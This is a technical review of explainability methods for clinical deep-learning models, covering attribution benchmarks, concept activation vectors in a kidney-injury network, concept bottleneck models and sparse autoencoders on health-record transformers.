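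The methods differed more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which implies about 41 hours, and Chefer was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. They call KernelSHAP and LIME "computationally infeasible" for these tasks, which is fair for an audit of a whole population. But 300 hours is about eight seconds per patient, which a doctor checking a single alert could tolerate. The stronger reason to avoid LIME is that it sometimes performed worse than chance.

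Chefer's method multiplies each attention weight by a gradient that measures how strongly the prediction responds to that weight, so its success does not contradict Jain and Wallace's results on raw weights. Suppose one visit has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.05, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 2. The first visit has the larger weight, but the second has the larger product, 0.2 compared with 0.03. Jain and Wallace could shuffle the weights without consequence in networks whose predictions barely responded to them, and multiplying by the gradient accounts for that weak response.

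The benchmark also left out raw attention weights, so it can't show whether they are faithful. Fan and colleagues' favourable conclusion about attention applies only to the gradient-weighted version. They suggest adding attention layers to make recurrent networks easier to explain, and report that this doesn't harm accuracy. That was roughly true for predicting death and length of stay, but for ketoacidosis the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057.

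### Whether deletion is a fair test

Deleting inputs can create records unlike those of any real patient. Removing the diabetes codes from a record but leaving the repeated glucose tests, for example, gives the model a combination that may never have appeared in its training data. Ismail and colleagues noted in their 2020 benchmark that the prediction might then get worse because the record is unusual, not because important information is missing. An attribution method could even score well by highlighting the inputs whose deletion causes the most errors of this kind.

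Deleting entries at random also produces strange records, so beating the random baseline is some evidence that a method has found something real. But the baseline is only a partial safeguard, because deleting a few closely related entries may produce a stranger record than deleting the same number at random.

The absence of a test is informative, so deleting a lactate result may lower the predicted risk whatever the lactate level was. When several entries contain the same information, deleting one may not change the prediction. For example, a diagnosis code, a prescription or a glucose result could each indicate diabetes, so each would look unimportant if deleted alone, even if the model relies on diabetes.

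Ismail and colleagues generated their own data, so they could replace deleted values with new ones from the same distribution and avoid creating strange records. They found that the methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy had, in most cases, the lowest precision and recall in identifying the right inputs. This is a serious problem for comprehensiveness, which gives higher scores to methods that cause larger drops. It doesn't overturn the MIMIC-IV rankings, but they are stronger evidence of which deletions change a model's output than of which inputs the model uses for real patients.

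An alternative is to test these methods on a task with a known answer. Hardt and colleagues trained a network to detect kidney injury that had already happened, which they defined using only creatinine and urine output. Integrated gradients ranked one of these two measurements first in 55% of cases, compared with 52% for plain gradients, 30% for attention and 10% for random choices. Some of the other inputs that integrated gradients ranked first could still be faithful to the network, which may have learned to use measurements that change along with creatinine.

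AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*, tested an attribution method by planting a known signal in patient records. They trained LSTMs on the records of 11,071 young children with respiratory symptoms to predict who would have asthma at school age. They then added an invented visit with a made-up diagnosis code to some of the records and retrained the networks. They explained the predictions with contextual decomposition, which follows the LSTM's calculations and splits each quantity into a part from the chosen visits and a part from everything else.

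The method always ranked the invented visit first when every child with later asthma had it and no other child did, and never did so when the visit was equally common in both groups and so carried no information. The method passed, but the test was easy because a single code was enough to identify the children with later asthma. AlSaad and colleagues did not insert a pattern spread over several visits, such as one code followed months later by another, which recurrent networks are supposed to be good at finding.

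## Clinical concepts in a kidney injury model's hidden state

Attribution methods score single entries in a record, such as one creatinine result. Doctors more often think about conditions like infection or dehydration, which affect many entries over several hours. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) looked for such conditions inside a recurrent network that predicted acute kidney injury. They adapted a technique from image recognition, in which researchers might collect pictures of stripes and test whether a network represents stripes and whether stripes affect its answers.

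The network had three recurrent layers. Its architecture came from a model DeepMind published in 2019 to predict kidney injury in patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Mincu and colleagues trained their version on MIMIC-III, using a dataset of 47,296 adults with 70,770 inputs for every hour in hospital. Each hour, the network predicted whether the patient would develop kidney injury of any severity within 48 hours.

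The model had an AUROC of 0.798 and an AUPRC of 0.491, although the paper's supplement gives the AUPRC as 0.446. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* notes that several models have since exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 during development, but that most have not been tested realistically.

### From example patients to a direction

The method starts with a rule for finding patients who illustrate a concept. For "exposure to a kidney-damaging drug", Mincu and colleagues selected patients with normal kidney function who received a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), such as naproxen, and then developed kidney injury. The controls also started with normal kidney function and developed kidney injury, but did not receive an NSAID beforehand. Since both groups developed the injury, any difference between them should reflect the drugs.

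The researchers then matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury and whether the patient died in hospital. An algorithm picked the controls who gave the smallest total difference on these five measures.

Next, they ran the trained network on both groups and recorded its activations, the numbers each layer produces at each hour. They sampled around ten hours per patient from a window such as the 24 hours before the injury. They also tried using only the last hour of the window, or the change from the first hour to the last.

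Finally, they trained a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart using only the activations of one layer. The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the list of activations, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction of its weights:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Moving the activations along $v$ makes them more like those of the concept group. If the classifier does significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels, Mincu and colleagues say the layer encodes the concept.

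### Presence and influence

A network can encode a concept without using it, so the researchers defined two scores. The first, tCA, measures whether the concept is becoming more present in a patient. It compares the direction in which the activations have moved over the last $d$ hours with the direction of the CAV:

$$\mathrm{tCA}_t = \frac{(a_t - a_{t-d}) \cdot v}{\lVert a_t - a_{t-d} \rVert}$$

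The score is 1 if the activations moved exactly along the CAV, 0 if they moved at right angles to it, and −1 if they moved in the opposite direction.

The second score, conceptual sensitivity (CS), measures influence. Let $h$ be the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into a predicted risk. Then

$$\mathrm{CS}_t = \nabla h(a_t) \cdot v$$

This is the rate at which the predicted risk rises as the activations move along the CAV.

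In a hypothetical layer with two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the predicted risk is $\sigma(2a_1 - 1)$. A patient takes an NSAID, and the activations move from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.9). If the CAV for NSAIDs is (0, 1), the activations have moved exactly in its direction, so tCA is 1. But the predicted risk stays at 50% because it depends only on $a_1$, which has not changed. The gradient of the risk is (0.5, 0), so CS is 0, meaning that the concept is present in the activations but has no influence on the prediction.

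Now suppose doctors had mostly given NSAIDs to patients with a high $a_1$. The classifier would use this difference too, and the CAV might tilt to (0.6, 0.8). The same patient would have a tCA of 0.8 and a CS of 0.3. NSAIDs would appear to raise the predicted risk, even though the network still doesn't use them. Matching is meant to prevent this, but it works only for the characteristics the researchers match on.

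CS also shrinks when the network is nearly certain. With the tilted CAV, a patient whose $a_1$ is 3 has a predicted risk of 99.3% and a CS of only 0.008. tCA measures change, so it is of little use for a concept that has been present throughout the last $d$ hours. Mincu and colleagues therefore suggest using both scores at the moment of an alert, when the predicted risk crosses a threshold.

### A test with known answers

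The researchers first tried the method on 10,000 artificial series with ten measurements at each of 100 time steps. Two concepts could independently switch on partway through a series. Each concept added a wave to a different five of the measurements and changed one of two labels.

The researchers trained a three-layer LSTM to predict both labels, then built CAVs from 100 series per concept. Using all the time steps in the window, the classifiers recognised the concepts in 89% to 93% of held-out examples. The tCA score was negative before a concept switched on and rose sharply when it did. For each label, only the corresponding concept had CS scores clearly different from zero, so the method could be used to identify which concept influenced which prediction.

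This test was easy because the concepts did not overlap, so neither concept's direction could be skewed towards the other's. In hospital patients, infection, low blood pressure and kidney-damaging drugs often occur together. The researchers' software can generate overlapping concepts, but they report results only for separate ones.

### What the kidney injury network represented

Mincu and colleagues tested four concepts on MIMIC-III. The table shows how often the classifier correctly classified held-out examples from the 24 hours before the injury. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

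| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 89% | 82% | 76% |
| NSAIDs | 80% | 66% | 60% |
| Antibiotics | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Sex | 49% | 50% | 51% |

The kidney injury concept was a deliberately circular check of the method. It compared patients who developed moderate injury with patients who developed none, which is close to what the network was trained to predict. The method passed, with a higher tCA score at the time of injury than 48 hours earlier and a positive CS for every patient and hour examined.

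The result for NSAIDs was weak. Presence scores were slightly higher just before the injury than when patients received the drug, but controls who had received no NSAID scored about the same near their own injury. CS showed only a small influence. Mincu and colleagues say that either the CAV missed the right direction or the network made little use of it. The fall in accuracy with depth, from 80% to 60%, fits the second explanation, since prescriptions are among the inputs and later layers may discard information that doesn't help the prediction. But accuracy also fell for kidney injury, which the network certainly needed.

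Antibiotics were a stand-in for bacterial infection, and so for sepsis, which often leads to kidney injury. All three classifiers were significantly better than chance, and CS was positive, but the classifiers were only 61% to 65% accurate. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023), which applied CAVs to heart recordings, considered a concept in a layer only if the classifier was more than 70% accurate. By that standard, antibiotics would fail in every layer and NSAIDs would pass only in the first.

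It is also unclear what the antibiotics direction represents. The list of drugs includes cefazolin, which surgeons routinely give to prevent infection, and several treatments for tuberculosis. It also includes gentamicin, colistin and vancomycin, which can themselves damage the kidneys. The groups were also not matched on injury severity. If patients on antibiotics had worse kidney injury, the CAV may partly point towards severe injury, which would give a positive CS even if the network had no representation of infection.

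In the example patient, tCA rose close to the kidney injury, not when the antibiotics were given. Mincu and colleagues take this as a sign that the CAV isn't simply detecting the prescription. That seems right, but we would expect the same pattern if the CAV were tracking the approaching injury.

### Why the result for sex proves little

The developers of the 2019 model had found that it performed worse for women, so Mincu and colleagues looked for a direction separating women from men. They tried three time windows in each of the three layers, and no classifier did significantly better than chance. Sex was not an input to the network, but it could have been inferred from other entries.

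They warn against concluding that the network doesn't rely on sex. The patients may have been too varied, or the window may have missed the hours when women and men differ. The sample was also small, with 500 hours from each group. At ten hours per patient, that is about 50 women and 50 men, all with kidney injury.

The classifier can also distinguish only groups that a straight boundary separates. Suppose a layer has two numbers, with older women at (1, 1), younger women at (−1, −1), older men at (1, −1) and younger men at (−1, 1). The two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, so a later layer could compute a patient's sex perfectly. But the average position of each sex is (0, 0), and no straight line separates women from men.

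A network with no information about sex could still perform worse for one sex. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine, so the same reading can indicate worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. Comparing the network's accuracy for each sex is a more direct check. The AUROC was 0.862 for women and 0.845 for men, which gives no sign of a disadvantage for women. However, both figures are well above the overall AUROC of 0.798, so they probably come from a different evaluation.

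### What the input rankings picked up

Mincu and colleagues also ranked the inputs by occlusion and by gradients, averaged over the test patients. They report that the two top-15 lists shared only creatinine and urea nitrogen, but only creatinine appears in both lists as printed.

The occlusion list starts with a warming blanket, followed by two entries about nitric oxide, a gas used to treat failing lungs. Fourteen of the list's 15 entries record only that something was present, and three of those 14 describe dialysis. The gradient list starts with Nephrocaps, a vitamin prescribed to dialysis patients. A reviewer might suspect that the network was partly identifying patients whose kidneys had already failed, which would be less useful than an early warning.

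Testing the four concepts would not have raised this suspicion, because concept methods can test only ideas that somebody thinks to try. But the rankings are not firm evidence. The researchers caution that both lists may have been distorted because the inputs mix yes-or-no values with measurements, most of which are missing at any given hour. They recommend using rankings and concepts together. For example, if a patient's activations move towards infection, a ranking might show which measurements caused the shift.

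### How far to trust a concept direction

Mincu and colleagues used simple rules to define the concepts in this experiment. A patient counted as an example of NSAID damage if kidney injury followed use of the drug, whether or not the drug had caused it. They accept that clinical concepts are harder to define by example than visual ones such as stripes, and planned to have clinicians review individual cases. They see the need for clinicians as a strength of the method because it lets clinicians decide which concepts matter.

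Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that a CAV's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random comparison examples, so using four times as many would halve the typical error. More examples don't help with confounding, however, because a larger sample of sicker patients gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

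*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls concepts entangled when the CAV for one also captures another, and warns that a measure of the first concept's influence will then include the second's. Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that matching may miss confounders. They suggest matching in other ways, or generating versions of the same patient with and without the concept, though they expect generating them to be difficult with so many inputs.

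Entanglement can make a concept seem important to a model that never learned to rely on it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on photographs that never contained a particular microscope-lens mark. They then added the mark to test images, making it more and more common in pictures of melanoma. The skin cancer classifier could not have learned to rely on the mark, but a linear classifier trained on its activations assigned the mark up to 12% of the total importance, and two CAV methods also gave the mark high scores.

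Their alternative, ICON, considers all the concepts and the outcome together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, and assigns variation that two concepts share to the stronger one. With ICON, the lens mark received less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. ICON also reports how much variation no listed concept explains, which would help a reviewer notice that something like dialysis was missing from the list. Its rule for shared variation could hide a weaker concept that a model does use. Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on images, not patient records.

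Another danger is that researchers keep adjusting choices such as the rule, window, layer and matching until they find the concept. With nine independent tests and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false discovery is 37%. Mincu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of confirmation bias. For antibiotics, they kept the type of window that had worked best for the earlier concepts, which limited their freedom to search. They did not fix all the definitions in advance or repeat the analysis at another hospital.

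To remedy this, they propose either measuring how much of the model's behaviour a set of concepts accounts for or testing a short list of concepts that doctors can act on, such as dehydration. But a high CS for dehydration would not show that giving fluids prevents the injury.

One clinician assessed the concepts and results, and no doctors used the explanations to make decisions. Mincu and colleagues call for studies of whether concept explanations help clinicians choose what to do and improve patient outcomes.

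### Building concepts into the model

CAVs look for concepts in a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model instead has to estimate a set of concepts first, and can use only those estimates to make its prediction:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $g$ might turn a record into scores for kidney function and lung function, and $f$ might be a logistic regression on those scores. When researchers have labels for the concepts, they can train both parts together by minimising

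$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_j\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A clinician can change a concept score and see exactly how the prediction changes. Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining neural network with concept-based explanations for ICU mortality prediction*, combined this idea with a recurrent network, using organ-failure scores as the concepts.

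Labelling concepts for thousands of patients takes a lot of expert time. *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns its own concepts instead. It used the first six hours of data from 15,552 MIMIC-III patients to predict who would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model first summarised each measurement, for example by its average, slope and share of time above a threshold. It then grouped the summaries into four concepts, using at most 40 features in total.

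With its features restricted this way, the model performed about as well as a logistic regression with the same number of features. Without the penalties that keep the concepts simple, it clearly beat an LSTM, although the researchers say this may be partly because LSTMs are hard to train.

An intensive care specialist looked at the concepts from two versions of the model. In the first, one concept combined urine output, blood pressure and urea nitrogen, and corresponded to kidney function. Others resembled sepsis and general severity of illness. The second version had some similar concepts, but it also had one that combined a measure of blood clotting with breathing rate, which made no obvious sense to the specialist. Since the two versions were about equally accurate, the sensible concepts in the first are not evidence that illness really divides into those concepts.

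Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed this ambiguity by letting an expert choose among several sets of predictive concepts. On health records, their method found four of five predefined concepts without labels. Letting experts choose the concepts that match their expectations makes the model more plausible, but it also creates another opportunity for confirmation bias.

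Even labelled concepts can carry hidden information. Suppose a model gives "severe lung disease" a score of 0.81 when it predicts the outcome and 0.79 when it doesn't. A doctor would read both as a yes, but the second stage can use the difference. Researchers call this concept leakage. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to reduce leakage in a model that identified acute respiratory distress syndrome in 1,953 MIMIC-IV patients. They used a language model to extract further concepts, such as pneumonia and heart failure, from clinical notes.

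On 50 new patients, the model with these extra concepts found 95% of the cases, compared with 57% for the original. But one of the extra concepts was the language model's assessment of whether the patient had the syndrome. The expert who labelled the patients had also read their notes, so this concept may have nearly duplicated the expert's label. The result is better evidence that notes help with diagnosis than that the new concepts reduce leakage.

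Narain and colleagues also corrected concept scores in patients the model had misclassified. In the original model, substituting the true values for three concepts fixed 24 of 77 missed cases and 40 of 46 false alarms. Substituting the training patients' median values, which contain no information about the individual, fixed just as many of each. Many of these predictions may have flipped because any large enough change to the scores would flip them. A doctor would not know in advance which predictions were wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how many correct predictions the same substitutions would have made wrong.

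Bottlenecks for data that change over time are still at an early stage. *TRACE* (2026), which applies one to repeated brain tumour scans, describes earlier work on concepts over time as far removed from judging how patients respond to treatment. *TimeSRL* (2026) uses a language model to write a readable summary of a person's behavioural data, then predict their mental health from the summary. Its developers have not tested how clinicians would use the summaries.

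In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) also predicted kidney injury, but after surgery and with a linear model instead of a recurrent network. An AI agent proposed yes-or-no questions, answered them from each patient's notes and selected the ten that predicted best. A team that included an anaesthesiologist reviewed the questions after each round. They noticed that the first set left out the type of surgery, and later asked for precise definitions, so "tachycardia" became a heart rate above 100 or palpitations.

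Over three rounds, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and then 0.73. The later scores may be too high because the team revised its instructions after seeing earlier results. On patients from a later period, the scores were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so most of the improvement was real, but the third round added nothing. An established risk score reached 0.67 on the same patients. Feng and colleagues used only past records from one medical centre, and say the model needs testing on new patients before clinicians use it.

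In a parallel project on head injuries in children, the review exposed a serious error. One of the agent's concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover from a scan. The team found that many of the children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed, and removed them from the data. The team later required each concept to raise or lower the risk in the direction a language model predicted. This rule made the prediction model look more sensible but could also hide problems, as it would have hidden the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project.

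## Sparse autoencoders: finding a model's patterns without naming them first

In the kidney injury network, Mincu and colleagues could find only the concepts they thought to test, and dialysis was not one of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train, without any medical labels, to find recurring patterns in the first network's activations. They work out what each pattern means afterward.

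### Rewriting a vector with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of scores $s$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from those scores. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used this version:

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc},\ K)$$
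$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,s + b_{dec}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one dictionary entry, which is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. Training adjusts the weights to make the copy as close as possible to the original, by minimising

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The network under study stays frozen throughout.

In an invented example, the hidden state is two numbers, (1.3, 1.6), and the dictionary has four entries. The encoder scores each entry by multiplying its direction by the hidden state, number by number, and adding the results.

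| Entry | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.30 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.60 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.08 |

If $K$ is 1, the autoencoder keeps only C, so it represents the two unlabelled numbers with a single entry of strength 2.06. The decoder multiplies C's direction by this strength and gets (1.24, 1.65), with a squared error of about 0.006.

The dictionary has more entries than the hidden state has numbers because a distributed representation can hold more facts than it has numbers, as long as only a few apply at once. Without the limit on active entries, A and B alone could copy any two-number state perfectly, and the dictionary would reveal nothing new. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown patterns, describes another way to keep the scores sparse, by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to their total size.

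To name an entry, researchers collect the moments when its score is highest and look for what those moments have in common. If C scores highest when creatinine is rising and urine output is falling, they might call it "acute kidney injury". Other entries may not match a medical concept so clearly, because the training loss measures how accurately the autoencoder copies its input, not whether its entries have medical meaning. A name based on the highest-scoring moments may also fit lower-scoring ones badly.

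### From single codes to groups of thirty

Sainsbury and colleagues studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that reads a record as a sequence of tokens. Each token stands for one event, such as a drug or a troponin result in the highest fifth of values. They trained a separate dictionary at each of ten points in the network, from its input to its output. Each dictionary rewrote a vector of 384 numbers using 16 of its 3,072 entries.

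On INSPECT, a dataset of about 19,000 outpatients, the average dictionary entry responded to 2.9 types of token at the input and 29.9 at layer 6. The share of entries that responded to only one type fell from 45.7% to 0.5%. One layer-6 entry from the MIMIC-IV dictionaries responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. Another, the strongest single predictor of death, responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also to a high white cell count.

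Sainsbury and colleagues interpret the change as a progression from codes to clinical concepts. The sedation entry fits that description, but they chose their examples partly because they were coherent. The vocabulary has only 220 token types, so the average layer-6 entry responds to about one in seven of them, and an entry that mixed unrelated events would also look broad. Most layer-6 entries (92.2%) drew over half their activity from a single category, but the categories were as broad as "laboratory result" or "medication".

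They then predicted death using logistic regression on either the sparse scores or the original dense vectors, averaged over each patient's record. A third model used only token counts. The table shows the AUROCs. eICU is a collection of intensive care records from 208 American hospitals.

| Data and period | Sparse scores | Dense vectors | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
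| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |

The last two rows, where the sparse scores look best, use the whole stay, which can include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment that reveal the outcome. An entry for such events would make this leak especially easy for logistic regression to use. When Sainsbury and colleagues cut off the record early enough to prevent the leak, the dense vectors did better in every dataset. The difference on eICU was small, and the INSPECT result is based on only 41 deaths, but on MIMIC-IV the sparse scores were worse than those from counting tokens.

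A hospital could keep the dense model for predictions and use the dictionary only to inspect it. But at layer 6 the dictionary missed about a tenth of the variation in the MIMIC-IV activations. If the dense model's advantage comes from that part, the dictionary can't explain it. A more flexible model than logistic regression might recover some of that advantage using the sparse scores.

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether the entries affect what the transformer does. FlatASCEND can generate simulated future records, and in these records patients who take warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, tend to have a higher INR, a measure of clotting time. If certain entries represent a high INR, weakening them should weaken this link. Replacing $h$ with its imperfect copy would introduce errors of its own, so they added only the change to the original vector:

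$$h' = h + W_{dec}(s' - s)$$

Here $s'$ is the edited list of scores. This reduced the noise about 86-fold. In the experiment with the largest effect, editing the INR entries weakened the link by 0.140 on the paper's scale, while editing the same number of random entries weakened it by 0.055 on average. But some of the random sets also had effects of about 0.14, so the experiment does not show that the INR entries have a special role.

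### A new training run gives a different dictionary

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs three times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They then paired each entry with its closest counterpart in the other runs, measuring closeness by the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A pair counted as a match if its cosine was above 0.7, meaning the directions were less than about 45 degrees apart.

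Even by this lenient standard, only 21% of the layer-6 entries for INSPECT recurred in all three runs, compared with 42.3% at the input, where many entries simply detect a token. An entry that seems to represent sedation in one run may therefore have no counterpart in another. The researchers caution against treating individual entries as robust biomarkers.

The dictionaries may still have more in common than their individual entries do. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six models of heart recordings, using 100,000 electrocardiograms linked to MIMIC-IV. Across seeds, the average cosine between matched entries ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. But the spaces covered by the most active entries overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78, where 1 is complete overlap. This comparison used up to 256 entries from each run in a 768-dimensional space, so random directions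 would overlap by about a third on the usual measure. The runs seem to learn much the same space but divide it into different entries.

Researchers can avoid the problem in practice by training one dictionary and keeping it. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Glyph*, using vectors from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They tested 4,285 entries for associations with 141 diseases that appeared one to four years after the scan. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 397 entries were associated with at least one disease, with 4,463 associations in total.

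The researchers then applied the frozen dictionaries to other patients. Of the 4,463 associations, 69.3% held in a separate group at the original site and 74.3% at a second site. A third site, in another state, had too few laboratory results, but 54.7% of the associations for scans and reports held there. An entry for liver cirrhosis and swollen veins predicted liver cancer in all four groups. A fixed entry can therefore track something real in new patients, but these results don't show that another training run would find the same entry.

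Holland and colleagues also found entries for tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery, which a prediction model could use as shortcuts. A reviewer with a prepared list of diseases might never have tested for them. However, an entry's association with a future disease doesn't show that any particular prediction relies on it.

### Entries with time windows and measurements

Entries in an ordinary sparse autoencoder's dictionary often respond to single events, while doctors recognise kidney injury from several measurements that change over hours. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dictionary built to represent such patterns, the Temporal Island SAE (TI-SAE). Each entry has a short list of measurements and up to four active periods, called islands.

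The method needs a trained model that produces a separate vector for each recorded measurement. It arranges these vectors in a grid, with a row for each of 48 hours and a column for each measurement. Write $h_{t,v}$ for the vector of measurement $v$ at hour $t$. The activation of entry $k$ at that hour is

$$A_{k,t} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v W_{k,v}\,(h_{t,v} \cdot d_k) + b_k\Big)$$

The sum covers only the measurements that staff recorded in that hour, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The direction $d_k$ sets which pattern the entry responds to, and the weights $W_{k,v}$ determine which measurements it uses. At most five of these weights are non-zero when the encoder reads the grid, and at most three when the decoder rebuilds it.

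A small network then places the time windows for each patient. Each window has a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$:

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A window centred on hour 24 with a width of three hours has a weight of 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.01 at hour 33. Activation outside the windows has almost no effect. The 1,280 entries give 5,120 possible windows, and TI-SAE uses 128 of them to rebuild each patient's grid.

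The dictionary describes the model's activations in general, so Yeo and colleagues trained a separate selector to find the windows that matter for each prediction. The selector learns to choose windows that are enough to reproduce the model's output and that change the output when removed.

The method was tested on 28,626 intensive care episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The five models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. Four of them are transformers: BAT, STraTS and two versions of a third, one of which was pretrained to forecast measurements. The fifth, HyMaTE, combines a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model.

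### How well the entries explain predictions

Yeo and colleagues measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction changes after removing the inputs a method ranks highest. They replaced each removed value with the patient's nearest value in time for the same measurement, and averaged the score over several amounts of removal, up to half the record. Higher scores are better, and each figure is an average over the three tasks and two datasets.

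| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Two-step saliency | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Clustered concepts | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
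| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| FIT | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Two-step saliency, the fix by Ismail and colleagues, scores hours and measurements separately. The clustered concepts are groups of similar activations, which the researchers used like concept activation vectors. WinIT extends FIT to windows of time, and TimeSHAP estimates Shapley values for sequences.

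TI-SAE did best on four of the five models, but this result depends on the replacement value. When Yeo and colleagues deleted the inputs instead, TI-SAE led only on the two versions of the first transformer. When they substituted each measurement's median, it led only on HyMaTE, by 0.099 to 0.098. Using a neighbouring value keeps the record realistic but, like Dynamask's averages, can make a measurement that has been abnormal for days look unimportant.

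The selector is also trained to do something close to what the test measures, while integrated gradients isn't. To see how much the selector contributed, the researchers trained a selector directly on the first transformer's hidden vectors. It scored 0.038 for predicting death in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.149 for the full TI-SAE, so the selector alone can't account for the result.

The time windows and organ groupings don't account for it either. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector scored 0.155 on the same task. TI-SAE's training normally penalises entries that mix organ systems. Removing that penalty raised its score to 0.184 but made the entries much harder to read, and the share with at least two measurements from one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. The tidy kidney and lung entries therefore partly reflect the penalty, not just what the model had learned.

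The entries affect the output when the model runs on the rebuilt activations. Switching off the 26 entries the selector ranked highest changed the predicted risk of death by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points for 26 entries chosen at random from those it selected.

### What the clinicians judged

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, named each entry based on its three main measurements, how strongly it was associated with death, and example patients. One entry combined rising creatinine and urea nitrogen with falling urine output, and Claude named it acute kidney injury with oliguria (low urine output). Patients with this entry active had about five times the odds of death. Another entry, for severe acidosis, combined two relevant measures of blood acidity with a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues could not tell whether the insulin reflected sicker patients with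 diabetes or a quirk of the data.

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated a sample of 30 labels from one transformer's dictionary. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, and no label received a 1. The lowest ratings often went to labels that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for an entry whose measurements couldn't distinguish between kinds of shock. The clinicians saw the same evidence as the language model, so their ratings show that the labels were reasonable summaries of that evidence, but not that the transformer uses each entry the way its label suggests.

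The same clinicians then compared written explanations for 50 patients. Claude wrote two for each patient, one from TI-SAE's five most important entries and their labels, and one from the 75 readings that integrated gradients ranked highest. It also had the patient's full data table both times. The clinicians' majority votes were:

| Question | TI-SAE better | Integrated gradients better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
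| Identifies clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Reflects the analysis behind it | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The last question was whether the text matched the list of entries or readings it came from, so a high score would not mean the text was faithful to the transformer. The clinicians often disagreed about individual patients. On the second question, they split 22 times, with one preferring each method.

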